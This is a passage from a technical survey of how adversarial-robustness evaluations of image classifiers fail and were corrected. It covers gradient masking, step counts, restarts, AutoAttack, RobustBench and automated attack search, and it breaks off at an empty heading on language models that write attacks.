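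The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector. For such defences, the edge points must be ones that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. An attack must pass both tests. The original attack on Yang and colleagues' defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests, and turned out to ignore the detector entirely. A new attack that matched the features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

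The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In the evaluation of EMPIR, a defence that takes a vote of three networks, the attack code pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because $h$ always labels the starting image correctly. The other evaluation was of Zhang and Wang's model, where SPSA and the unbounded attack also revealed no problem. Here the random attack found planted examples more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points, so passing the test was only weak evidence that the evaluation's attack was strong.

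An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the improved attacks that had broken the thirteen defences, and four of these still scored below 0.95. On Mustafa and colleagues' defence, the original PGD left a robust accuracy of 32.32%, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and a third attack, FAB, left 0.71%. As the researchers made the test harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell while FAB's stayed at 1.0. Auto-PGD had exposed most of the defence's weakness, but its falling score correctly indicated that a stronger attack existed.

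It is less clear how often the test would fail a sound evaluation, since none of the thirteen original evaluations was sound. The only evidence comes from the improved attacks, nine of which passed. The test also needs changes when the last layer isn't linear. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to an ensemble and to a defence that compares features with fixed class centres, but they think adapting it may be impossible for some classifiers built on generative models. Because $h$ has only two classes, the test can't show whether an attack chooses its target class well. Attacks that use the DLR loss can't run on $h$ without a change of loss, because DLR needs at least three classes.

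## Published evaluations that more steps corrected, and those they did not

Many defences have looked robust under 10 to 50 steps of PGD, then lost most of their accuracy when other researchers attacked them again. The researchers corrected some of these evaluations with little more than a longer run and larger steps. They corrected others only after changing how they computed the gradient or attacking a simpler version of the model.

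### Ensemble Diversity

Pang and colleagues' defence combines the predictions of several networks. Training pushes the networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes, so that an image that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget ε of 0.01, for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The attack took ten steps of ε/10, just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget.

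Tramèr and colleagues saw several warning signs in the published results before they ran any experiments. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model, and the developers did not comment on this. The basic iterative method (BIM) also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differ only in that PGD starts from a random point. The short steps probably explain this, because ten steps of ε/10 can't always move a pixel from a random start to the edge it needs to reach.

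The defense's developers had used many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and a version with momentum) are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. Tramèr and colleagues used the developers' code and already-trained networks, and changed the attack a little at a time.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
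| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack, 20 steps | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Increasing the step size caused more than half of the 38-point drop in accuracy under a single run of PGD. Then increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered accuracy by another 16 points.

More steps corrected most of the error, but the measured robust accuracy stayed at 10% when PGD ran for more than 250 steps. The attack would therefore have passed the doubling test, although the true robust accuracy was zero. Finding the remaining adversarial examples took restarts and the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image far outside the budget and follows the border between the classes back towards the original.

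Pintor and colleagues reduced accuracy under attack from 48% to 0% on 100 images just by raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. They give their budget as 0.031, about three times larger, which would make the attack much easier. However, 48% at that budget is hard to reconcile with the developers' 30.4% at 0.02, since a larger budget should give lower accuracy. The two results show that ten steps were far too few, but aren't directly comparable with the table.

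### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and an attacked copy of it. If $z(x)$ is the vector of logits and $x'$ is the attacked copy, training minimises

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(z(x),\,z(x')\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of logits and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance matters. The developers claimed an accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. They used targeted attacks, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which are easier to resist than attacks that accept any wrong label.

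Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, first used the developers' evaluation code. Raising its PGD attack from the default 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own targeted PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave 98.6% of the images the attack's target label. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

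At this budget, the attack also reduced an undefended network's accuracy to about zero. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss at every step for one image and found that the attack succeeded on both networks but took more steps on the defended one. They report the same pattern for images in general. The defence slowed the attack without making the network more robust.

The 0.6% doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, because the two figures may come from different networks. Kannan and her co-authors acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that they had used other, unreleased models for the paper. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to release the exact model they evaluated, partly because releasing a different one makes such comparisons inexact.

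Engstrom and colleagues also found reasons to doubt the defence in its training method. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, whereas the form of logit pairing above minimises it on clean images and only adds a penalty for differences between the logits. The attacks used in training were also targeted, so the network was not trained against the worst change within the budget. Plots of the loss around test images showed that the defence sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surface bumpier, which makes the gradient less useful to PGD.

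### When restarts matter more than steps

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* also proposed two methods that need less computation and don't use attacked images during training. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested both methods, along with adversarial logit pairing, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained the clean-pairing and squeezing networks themselves because the developers hadn't released any.

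They first tried many combinations of step size and step count, then restarted the attack from many random points. The results below are for 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, at a budget of 76.5 out of 255 brightness levels. SPSA is the gradient-free attack described earlier, and "half adversarial" means training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Training | SPSA | PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | PGD, 200 steps of 50 | The same, 10,000 restarts |
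|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 44.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 54.1% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Half adversarial | 92.7% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Half adversarial, with adversarial logit pairing | 95.1% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55, so it could move a pixel by at most 102 levels, or 1.33 times the budget. Using more and larger steps cut the accuracy of logit squeezing by 31.6 points, to 39.0%, and the restarts cut it by another 34 points. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 5.0%, which the changes to the steps alone would not have shown.

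To see why so many restarts were needed, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from all 10,000 starting points for single images on the clean-pairing network. On some images, only a few starts reached a loss of 2.3, the level at which a ten-class network must be wrong. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on an image, ten restarts have about a 1% chance of breaking it, while 10,000 are almost certain to. Running 10,000 restarts of 200 steps each requires two million gradient computations per image.

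A short attack can rank defences in the wrong order. Mosbach and colleagues used targeted attacks with a budget of 16 levels to test the logit-pairing model that its developers had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training | No attack | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | The same, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
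| Fully adversarial | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Fully adversarial, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looks the most robust of the three against a ten-step attack, but it is by far the least robust against the strongest attack. Its higher starting accuracy makes this harder to notice.

Adversarial logit pairing may still add a little robustness to adversarial training. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% for half-adversarial training, but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.7% for fully adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or came from a loss surface that was still hard to search. The changes in accuracy under attack are weak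 evidence for the method because they are not all positive and are small compared with the effect of the attack settings.

### The attack that needed a million iterations

Carlini and colleagues cite Qian and Wegman (2018), *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, for attacks needing a million steps. The slow attack was on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST classifier, which Qian and Wegman had downloaded for comparison. Attacks on Qian and Wegman's own defence converged much sooner.

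Their defence limits how fast a network's outputs can change. If the attacker changes the image by a distance $d$ under the ℓ2 norm, each logit changes by at most $d$. The highest logit can fall by $d$ while another rises by $d$, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2d$. If the gap starts at $g$, the label therefore cannot change while

$$d<\frac{g}{2}.$$

The classifier is then trained to make the gaps as large as possible. The table gives accuracy on MNIST when the attacker may change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3.

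| Iterations | Ordinary network | Madry and colleagues | Qian and Wegman | Qian and Wegman, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 51.5% | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 16.0% | 20.1% | 24.4% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 24.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 7.6% | 20.1% | 24.4% |

Madry and colleagues' network looks more than twice as robust as either of Qian and Wegman's after 1,000 iterations, but less robust than both after 10,000. The doubling test would have revealed this early, because Madry and colleagues' network loses an average of about 11 points of accuracy per doubling over that range. It still loses about 0.7 points per doubling between 100,000 and a million iterations, so 7.6% may still be too high.

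Qian and Wegman ran these iterations with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed distance. On one image of a zero, the attack found an adversarial example at a distance of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and another at 2.1 after 10,000. Only the second was within the limit of 3, so the image counted as correctly classified until the attack found it. Some of the million iterations therefore went into shrinking changes that already fooled the network. PGD might have needed far fewer iterations.

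The comparison also puts Madry and colleagues' network at a disadvantage, because they trained it to resist changes measured by the ℓ∞ norm and it was tested under a different norm. Its failure there does not refute their claim. Qian and Wegman chose the network because it was the strongest model available.

Qian and Wegman attribute their networks' flat curves to the guarantee, but it covers only part of the result. The logit gap must exceed 6 to guarantee that no change to the image within a distance of 3 alters the label. The average gap on their network without adversarial training was 2.8, which guarantees the label only up to a distance of 1.4. For an average image, the evidence of robustness at a distance of 3 is that the attack failed, as with any other defence.

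On CIFAR-10, ten runs of 1,000 iterations each reduced the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 8.7%, while one run of 10,000 iterations reduced it to 9.0%. The difference is small, but it agrees with Mosbach and colleagues' findings on restarts.

### Masking that a network learns

Logit pairing and squeezing change only how a network is trained, so the masking comes from what the network has learned. The masking was also learned in the network that Gomes trained against single-step attacks, and PGD then broke that network completely.

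Adversarial training with single-step attacks doesn't always fail. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, cite fast adversarial training, which starts these attacks from random points, as a success that came from returning to an idea others had wrongly dismissed.

A network can also learn to resist ten steps of PGD without being robust, as Li and colleagues' unstable TRADES network did. Carlini and colleagues warn against evaluating a network with the attack used to train it, even if that attack is the strongest known for the threat model. Training has adapted the network to that attack, so it is probably no longer the strongest one against that network.

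A weak training attack can also cancel the benefit of adversarial training. If a defence stops the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. k-Winners-Take-All is one of the clearest cases.

### k-Winners-Take-All

This defence replaces a network's usual activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer outputs 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.20, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.70, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.71, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.71 and 0. Across many layers, such switches make the logits jump. Xiao and colleagues intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker.

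"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" reported CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Both networks kept only the largest tenth of the activations in each layer. The gradient attacks took 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts.

The developers measured accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm, but some of the attacks optimised for small changes under the ℓ2 norm. These should have done much worse than the attacks designed for ℓ∞, yet the published results were often within a few points of each other. That suggests the ℓ∞ attacks were working badly too.

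The developers also used transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't test claims of robust accuracy below about 50%. Both of the developers' figures were at or below that level.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly without improving reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the correct class's lead over the others along a random direction close to an ordinary image. The lead stayed roughly constant between sudden jumps to new levels. The plot covered changes of at most 0.1% of the input, so the gradient at any point described only a tiny region around it. A step of normal size crossed many jumps that the gradient could not predict, and taking ten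 times as many steps did not help.

They needed a direction that held over a much larger region, so they averaged the gradient over random changes to the image. For each change $\delta_j$ they also used its opposite. Apart from a constant factor, which has no effect once PGD takes the sign, the averaged gradient is

$$\bar g(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,y)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,y)\big],$$

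with $M=20{,}000$ and each $\delta_j$ drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, the same size as the budget. Averaging over this distance smooths out the individual jumps and leaves the general slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on the ordinary network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

This attack on k-Winners-Take-All used fewer steps than the one that had failed, but each step took far more computation. In total it computed two million gradients per image, as many as Mosbach and colleagues used for 10,000 restarts on MNIST. Restarts made sense on MNIST because some starting points led to adversarial examples. On k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient was unreliable everywhere, so it made more sense to use the gradients to improve each step.

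Averaging gradients, as the formula does, doesn't measure the jumps, because each gradient describes only the slope between two jumps. In the rounding defence described earlier, every gradient is zero, so the average would be zero too. Tramèr and colleagues had expected to estimate the gradient from differences in the loss, which do include the jumps. That would be safer for a defence whose output is flat between jumps.

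Pintor and colleagues' less thorough repair lowered robust accuracy from 0.67 to 0.09. They averaged gradients over 2,000 random changes, a tenth as many as Tramèr and colleagues used, so the noise in each average was about three times as large.

Two of their indicators still fired after the repair. The loss was still changing too much at the end of the run on 6% of images, and the attack with no limit on how much it could change an image failed on two images out of ten. They concluded that more steps or more smoothing could lower the figure further. The indicators correctly showed that a stronger attack was possible, which someone who saw only the drop from 0.67 to 0.09 might have missed.

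Auto-PGD without averaging left accuracy at 0.35 with cross-entropy and 0.28 with the DLR loss. Its automatic step size corrected part of the error, but it could not fix a gradient that was accurate only for very small changes to the input.

### Averaging or targeting the wrong thing

Tramèr and colleagues also needed better gradients to attack Mixup Inference, a defence that mixes each input with randomly chosen images from other classes and averages the resulting logits. The version they studied used 15 mixtures, each containing 60% of the input. The developers reported about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under their adaptive attack and 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. The network without the defence scored 42.5%.

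The developers' attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images. If each run fails, their average is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in the attack and averaged over the mixtures at every step, so each step followed a more stable gradient. With 50 steps of size 1/255, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to that of the undefended network. They used no restarts because the mixing made the attack computationally intensive, so a stronger attack might reduce accuracy further.

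The loss was the problem in attacks on one group of generative classifiers, which score each class by how well a model of that class can reproduce the image and its label. Each score combines four terms and uses random samples. Tramèr and colleagues first tried more PGD steps and more samples, but neither improved the attack.

Thousands of random changes reduced accuracy on MNIST below 50%, but this result was misleading. The scores varied so much between runs that the defence mislabelled 5% to 10% of unchanged images, so repeated attempts eventually produced an error by chance. Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms and found that only the one for the label differed much between classes. They attacked that term alone, using 100 random samples instead of 10, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The resulting images also reliably fooled the classifier when it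 used 10 samples again.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines randomness with an unusual way of voting. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and passes them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits. A procedure called CrossMax then combines these in three stages:

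1. For each layer, subtract the highest logit, so that the layer's preferred class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest of its scores across the layers.
3. For each class, return the $k$-th highest score. The released code uses $k=3$.

A simpler example has three layers, two classes and $k=2$. The layers' logits for cat and dog are (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 6). The first stage turns these into (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−4, 0), and the second changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The second-highest scores are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is cat. If an attacker raises the third layer's logit for dog from 6 to 20, the answer is still cat, whereas a simple average would switch to dog.

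The same property makes the gradient less useful. The score of −2 for dog comes entirely from the first layer, so reducing cat's lead in the second layer doesn't improve PGD's objective until the order of the scores changes.

The developers claimed 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They also showed that when attacks could change an image without limit and targeted a class such as "cat", the resulting images had recognisable cat features. Robust networks often have this property, so it suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

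Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the developers' code and attacked it at 8/255. The accuracies below are averages of ten runs on 100 test images. "No CrossMax" means that they attacked a version of the defence that averages the layers' logits, then tested the resulting images on the full defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
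| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, no CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| PGD, no CrossMax, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with margin loss and more steps and samples | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Auto-PGD, no CrossMax, with EOT, 100 steps | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| The same, with a larger budget at the start | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| The same, with 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the PGD and Auto-PGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

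Plain PGD with 500 steps did better than AutoAttack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the many steps helping it cope with the randomness. But it still failed to break more than half of the CIFAR-10 images. Removing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on that dataset, 21.4 points. Once the gradient was usable, increasing Auto-PGD from 100 to 1,000 steps gained only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

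The attack with a larger starting budget allows changes of three times the real budget for the first 30% of the steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the budget itself for the rest. Its results are valid under the threat model because only the final image has to be within the budget.

Zhang and colleagues had diagnosed the problem before they built these attacks. They plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes. Fixing the random numbers removed the spikes but left a large local optimum, which showed that randomness was only part of the problem. They also applied Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples. The original evaluation's attack found only 60% of them, and the pass mark was 95%.

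The first version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and wrongly measured each one's perturbation limit from the image produced by the previous attack, instead of from the original image. The total change after $k$ attacks could therefore be as large as $k$ times the allowed limit, and in practice it reached ten times the limit. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. In a new version, on which Fort commented, Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and added those of a separate evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein.

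Their corrected code saves the final images to disk, and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data. Checking each saved image against its original catches this kind of error however the attack produced the image. The corrected accuracies are still far below the original claims, although the 10.9% was measured on 100 images, so the choice of images alone gives it a standard error of about 3 points.

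### What separated the two groups beforehand

For the evaluations that more steps corrected, multiplying the step count by the step size often gave the first clue to the problem. The attack on Ensemble Diversity could move a pixel by exactly the perturbation budget, and Mosbach and colleagues' default settings allowed 1.25 to 1.33 times the budget. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All, as Pintor and colleagues reproduced it with 50 steps, could move a pixel by almost five times the budget, so it did not fail for lack of distance. The run may still have been too short for other reasons.

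The variation in the loss close to an image separated the two groups more sharply. Pintor and colleagues measured how much the loss varies between nearby points and found an average of 0.014% for Ensemble Diversity and 41% for k-Winners-Take-All, against a threshold of 10%. The test takes about 100 forward passes per image, so an evaluator can run it before a long attack. Larger steps and a longer run are the natural choice when the variation is small and the attack can barely cross the perturbation budget, but if the variation is large, averaging the gradient should come first.

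The design of each defence also gave clues about gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in Ensemble Diversity's training objective that seemed likely to mask gradients, and correctly expected standard attacks to work. The discontinuities in k-Winners-Take-All and the randomness and voting in Ensemble Everything Everywhere were visible in the code.

More steps only partly corrected the evaluations of logit pairing and logit squeezing. The networks contained nothing that blocked a gradient, but their loss surfaces were distorted enough that the attack also needed thousands of restarts on MNIST. Comparing PGD with SPSA would have warned evaluators of the problem. On the logit-squeezing network, accuracy was 16.5 points lower under SPSA than under the default PGD attack, while the gap was only 2.9 points on the half-adversarial network without logit pairing. SPSA ran for 200 steps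 and PGD for 40, which may explain the smaller gap but probably not the larger one.

Larger perturbation budgets revealed problems with two of the defences that needed a different attack loss. At a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, which is enough to turn every image grey, the generative classifiers kept some accuracy and the error-correcting-code defence kept nearly 40%. The latter's developers had cited its falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but had overlooked how high accuracy remained at the end of the curve.

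A smooth loss surface doesn't rule out masking. The distilled network with the saturated softmax had a variation of zero in the same test, so the evaluator also has to check for zero gradients.

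## What standard and automated attacks can and cannot replace

Specialists repaired most of these evaluations by hand, one defence at a time. Few developers have the time or experience to do this, so researchers have tried to automate it. They first used a fixed set of attacks, then programs that search for a suitable attack, and since 2025 they have used language models that write the attack code.

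### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, in 100 steps for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a target class, with the same nine targets and 100 steps each.
4. Square Attack, a gradient-free random search limited to 5,000 queries.

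The program runs the four attacks in this order and passes only the surviving images on to the next attack. An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, so the order mainly affects the running time. On an undefended network, the first 100 steps break almost all images, whereas an image that survives all four attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

The attacks tend to fail on different defences. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255:

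| Defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
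| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

FAB did not lower the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, which stayed at 79.28%, the same as on unchanged images. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across 49 deterministic models, it was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind.

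AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure on 48 of those 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so an evaluator can't choose too small a step size or stop adjusting the attack once the result looks good. Different groups can also compare their figures directly. But the suite can't adapt to how a particular defence works, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test.

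A separate version of AutoAttack handles randomised classifiers. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step and uses untargeted losses, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the classifier. FAB is left out because its images lie so close to the boundary between classes that a new random draw can easily restore the correct label. In nine tests of randomised models, accuracy under attack was always below the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

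According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack also prints a warning when it detects problems such as randomness or zero gradients. The evaluator still has to repair the attack.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy, using AutoAttack as its standard test. To make this test more meaningful, it accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients and classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. Its maintainers also invite outside adaptive evaluations and list the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack result.

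AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of MeanSparse, which was second on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. MeanSparse adds an operation to the top-ranked network after training. AutoAttack measured 75.28% robust accuracy for MeanSparse at 8/255, which would have put it ahead of the top-ranked network, at 73.71%. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gets a better gradient through the added operation, lowered the figure for MeanSparse to 73.10%.

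The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse appeared to raise a network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, until BPDA reduced it to 42.25%. On both lists, a gain of about two points under the fixed suite became a small loss under the adapted attack. These errors are much smaller than those from 2020, but they were enough to change the ranking.

RobustBench flags a result as potentially unreliable if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. This is a known sign of masked gradients, and k-Winners-Take-All shows it in the table above. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, because a gradient-free attack may also fail. For example, it would miss Zhang and Xu's model, even though the cross-entropy attack alone failed on about two-thirds of the images that the full suite broke.

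A flag doesn't always mean that the final figure is far wrong. On one MNIST classifier, Square Attack left 93.97% robust accuracy and the best gradient attack left 94.88%, so a rule of this kind would flag it. But a mathematical proof shows that the classifier's robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so AutoAttack's combined figure of 93.96% is at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

### Where the fixed suite falls short

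Pintor and colleagues' re-tests give a rough idea of how much a standard attack can do unaided. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and with DLR on seven defences whose original evaluations were flawed. The better of the two results was within two points of their hand-repaired attack for four of the seven defences. Two of these four, the distilled network and Deep Neural Rejection, have unusual output scales that each defeat one of the losses but not the other.

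On the other three defences, the better standard result was 12 to 50 points too high. Attacks on random image transformations and k-Winners-Take-All needed averaged gradients, and attacks on JPEG compression needed BPDA.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) uses CIFAR-10 to compare AutoAttack with the paper's own program, Adaptive AutoAttack, which searches for an attack suited to each defence.

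| Defence | What obstructs the attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Detector | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| JPEG compression with distorted scores | Missing derivative, output scale | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| Random rotation, on an adversarially trained network | Randomness | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Carmon and colleagues | Nothing added to the network | 59.53% | 59.51% |

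Stutz and colleagues' classifier rejects images on which it has low confidence, so an attack has to produce a confident mistake. The DLR loss is poorly suited to this because it was designed to ignore the overall scale of the logits, so it gives little reward for confidence. Adaptive AutoAttack found that a margin computed from the probabilities worked much better than the DLR loss.

The JPEG row understates AutoAttack's problem, because Yao and colleagues had added BPDA to AutoAttack for a fair comparison. Without BPDA, none of its gradient attacks would have worked. The remaining gap came mainly from a layer that distorts the output scores. Adaptive AutoAttack removed this layer when computing gradients, and robust accuracy fell to within 0.1 points of what the same network scores without the defence.

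On five leading adversarially trained classifiers, including Carmon and colleagues', the search lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points. AutoAttack therefore works well on defences that change only how a network is trained, provided the training has not produced a new form of gradient masking.

### Searching for an attack

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Adaptive AutoAttack is a partial answer, since a program can try many strategies and keep the ones that work.

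The program first looks for a version of the defended network that is easier to attack. It runs Auto-PGD with BPDA at each possible place in the network, and then with each removable layer taken out. For BPDA it can use the identity function or train a small network to imitate the blocked component. Against thermometer encoding, robust accuracy was 18.5% with the identity function and 3.7% with a trained network.

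Next, it chooses among eight attack algorithms, many loss functions, and settings such as the step count and the number of gradients to average. It tries 64 combinations on 100 images, keeps the best 16 and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best four and tests them on 400. This takes at most

$$64\times100+16\times200+4\times400=11{,}200$$

attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 to try every combination on a test set of 10,000. The program then repeats the search on the images that the winning attack failed to break, until it has a sequence of three attacks. It checks every image it produces against the original defence, so a poor substitute network can waste time but can't produce a false success.

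Yao and colleagues report that their automated search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models. With the standard settings, only nine models show a gain of three points or more, and the largest gain is 38.1 points. The tenth is an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, tested at 4/255. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 64.91%, and the search reached only 63.56% with a limit of three seconds per image for each attack. With a limit of 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, and the final attack took another 38. An evaluator who stopped after the standard search would have judged the defence sound and overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 45.86 points.

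There is also a risk of circularity, because Yao and colleagues took the building blocks from published attacks, some of which had been designed for defences in the test. They checked this by comparing the program with three handmade attacks that it could not copy:

| Defence | Best handmade attack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | 31.6% | 26.87% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 0.16% | 2.31% |
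| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 0% | 3.07% |

The first result used a sequence of eight attacks instead of three. For the last defence, the program could not use Tramèr and colleagues' search along a line between two images, but it found that a relatively weak form of PGD avoids the detector because it doesn't produce overconfident mistakes. Three defences are too few for a general conclusion, but the results show that an automated search can build a different successful attack from known components.

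*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program with more than 50 attacks that first screens a model for masked gradients, then uses the results to decide which attacks to run, moving to stronger ones as needed. In Talluri's own tests, 92% of the configurations that the program flagged did have masked gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models it missed. One of the program's tests is the first-order condition described earlier, which can give a saturated network a perfect score.

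The program also ranks models with a quick measure that needs no attack. Talluri reports a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 between this ranking and AutoAttack's. At 0.81, if there are no ties, the two rankings disagree on about one pair of models in ten. That may be good enough to decide which models to test first, but an evaluator would still have to run the attacks before reporting a robust accuracy.

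### Language models that write attacks

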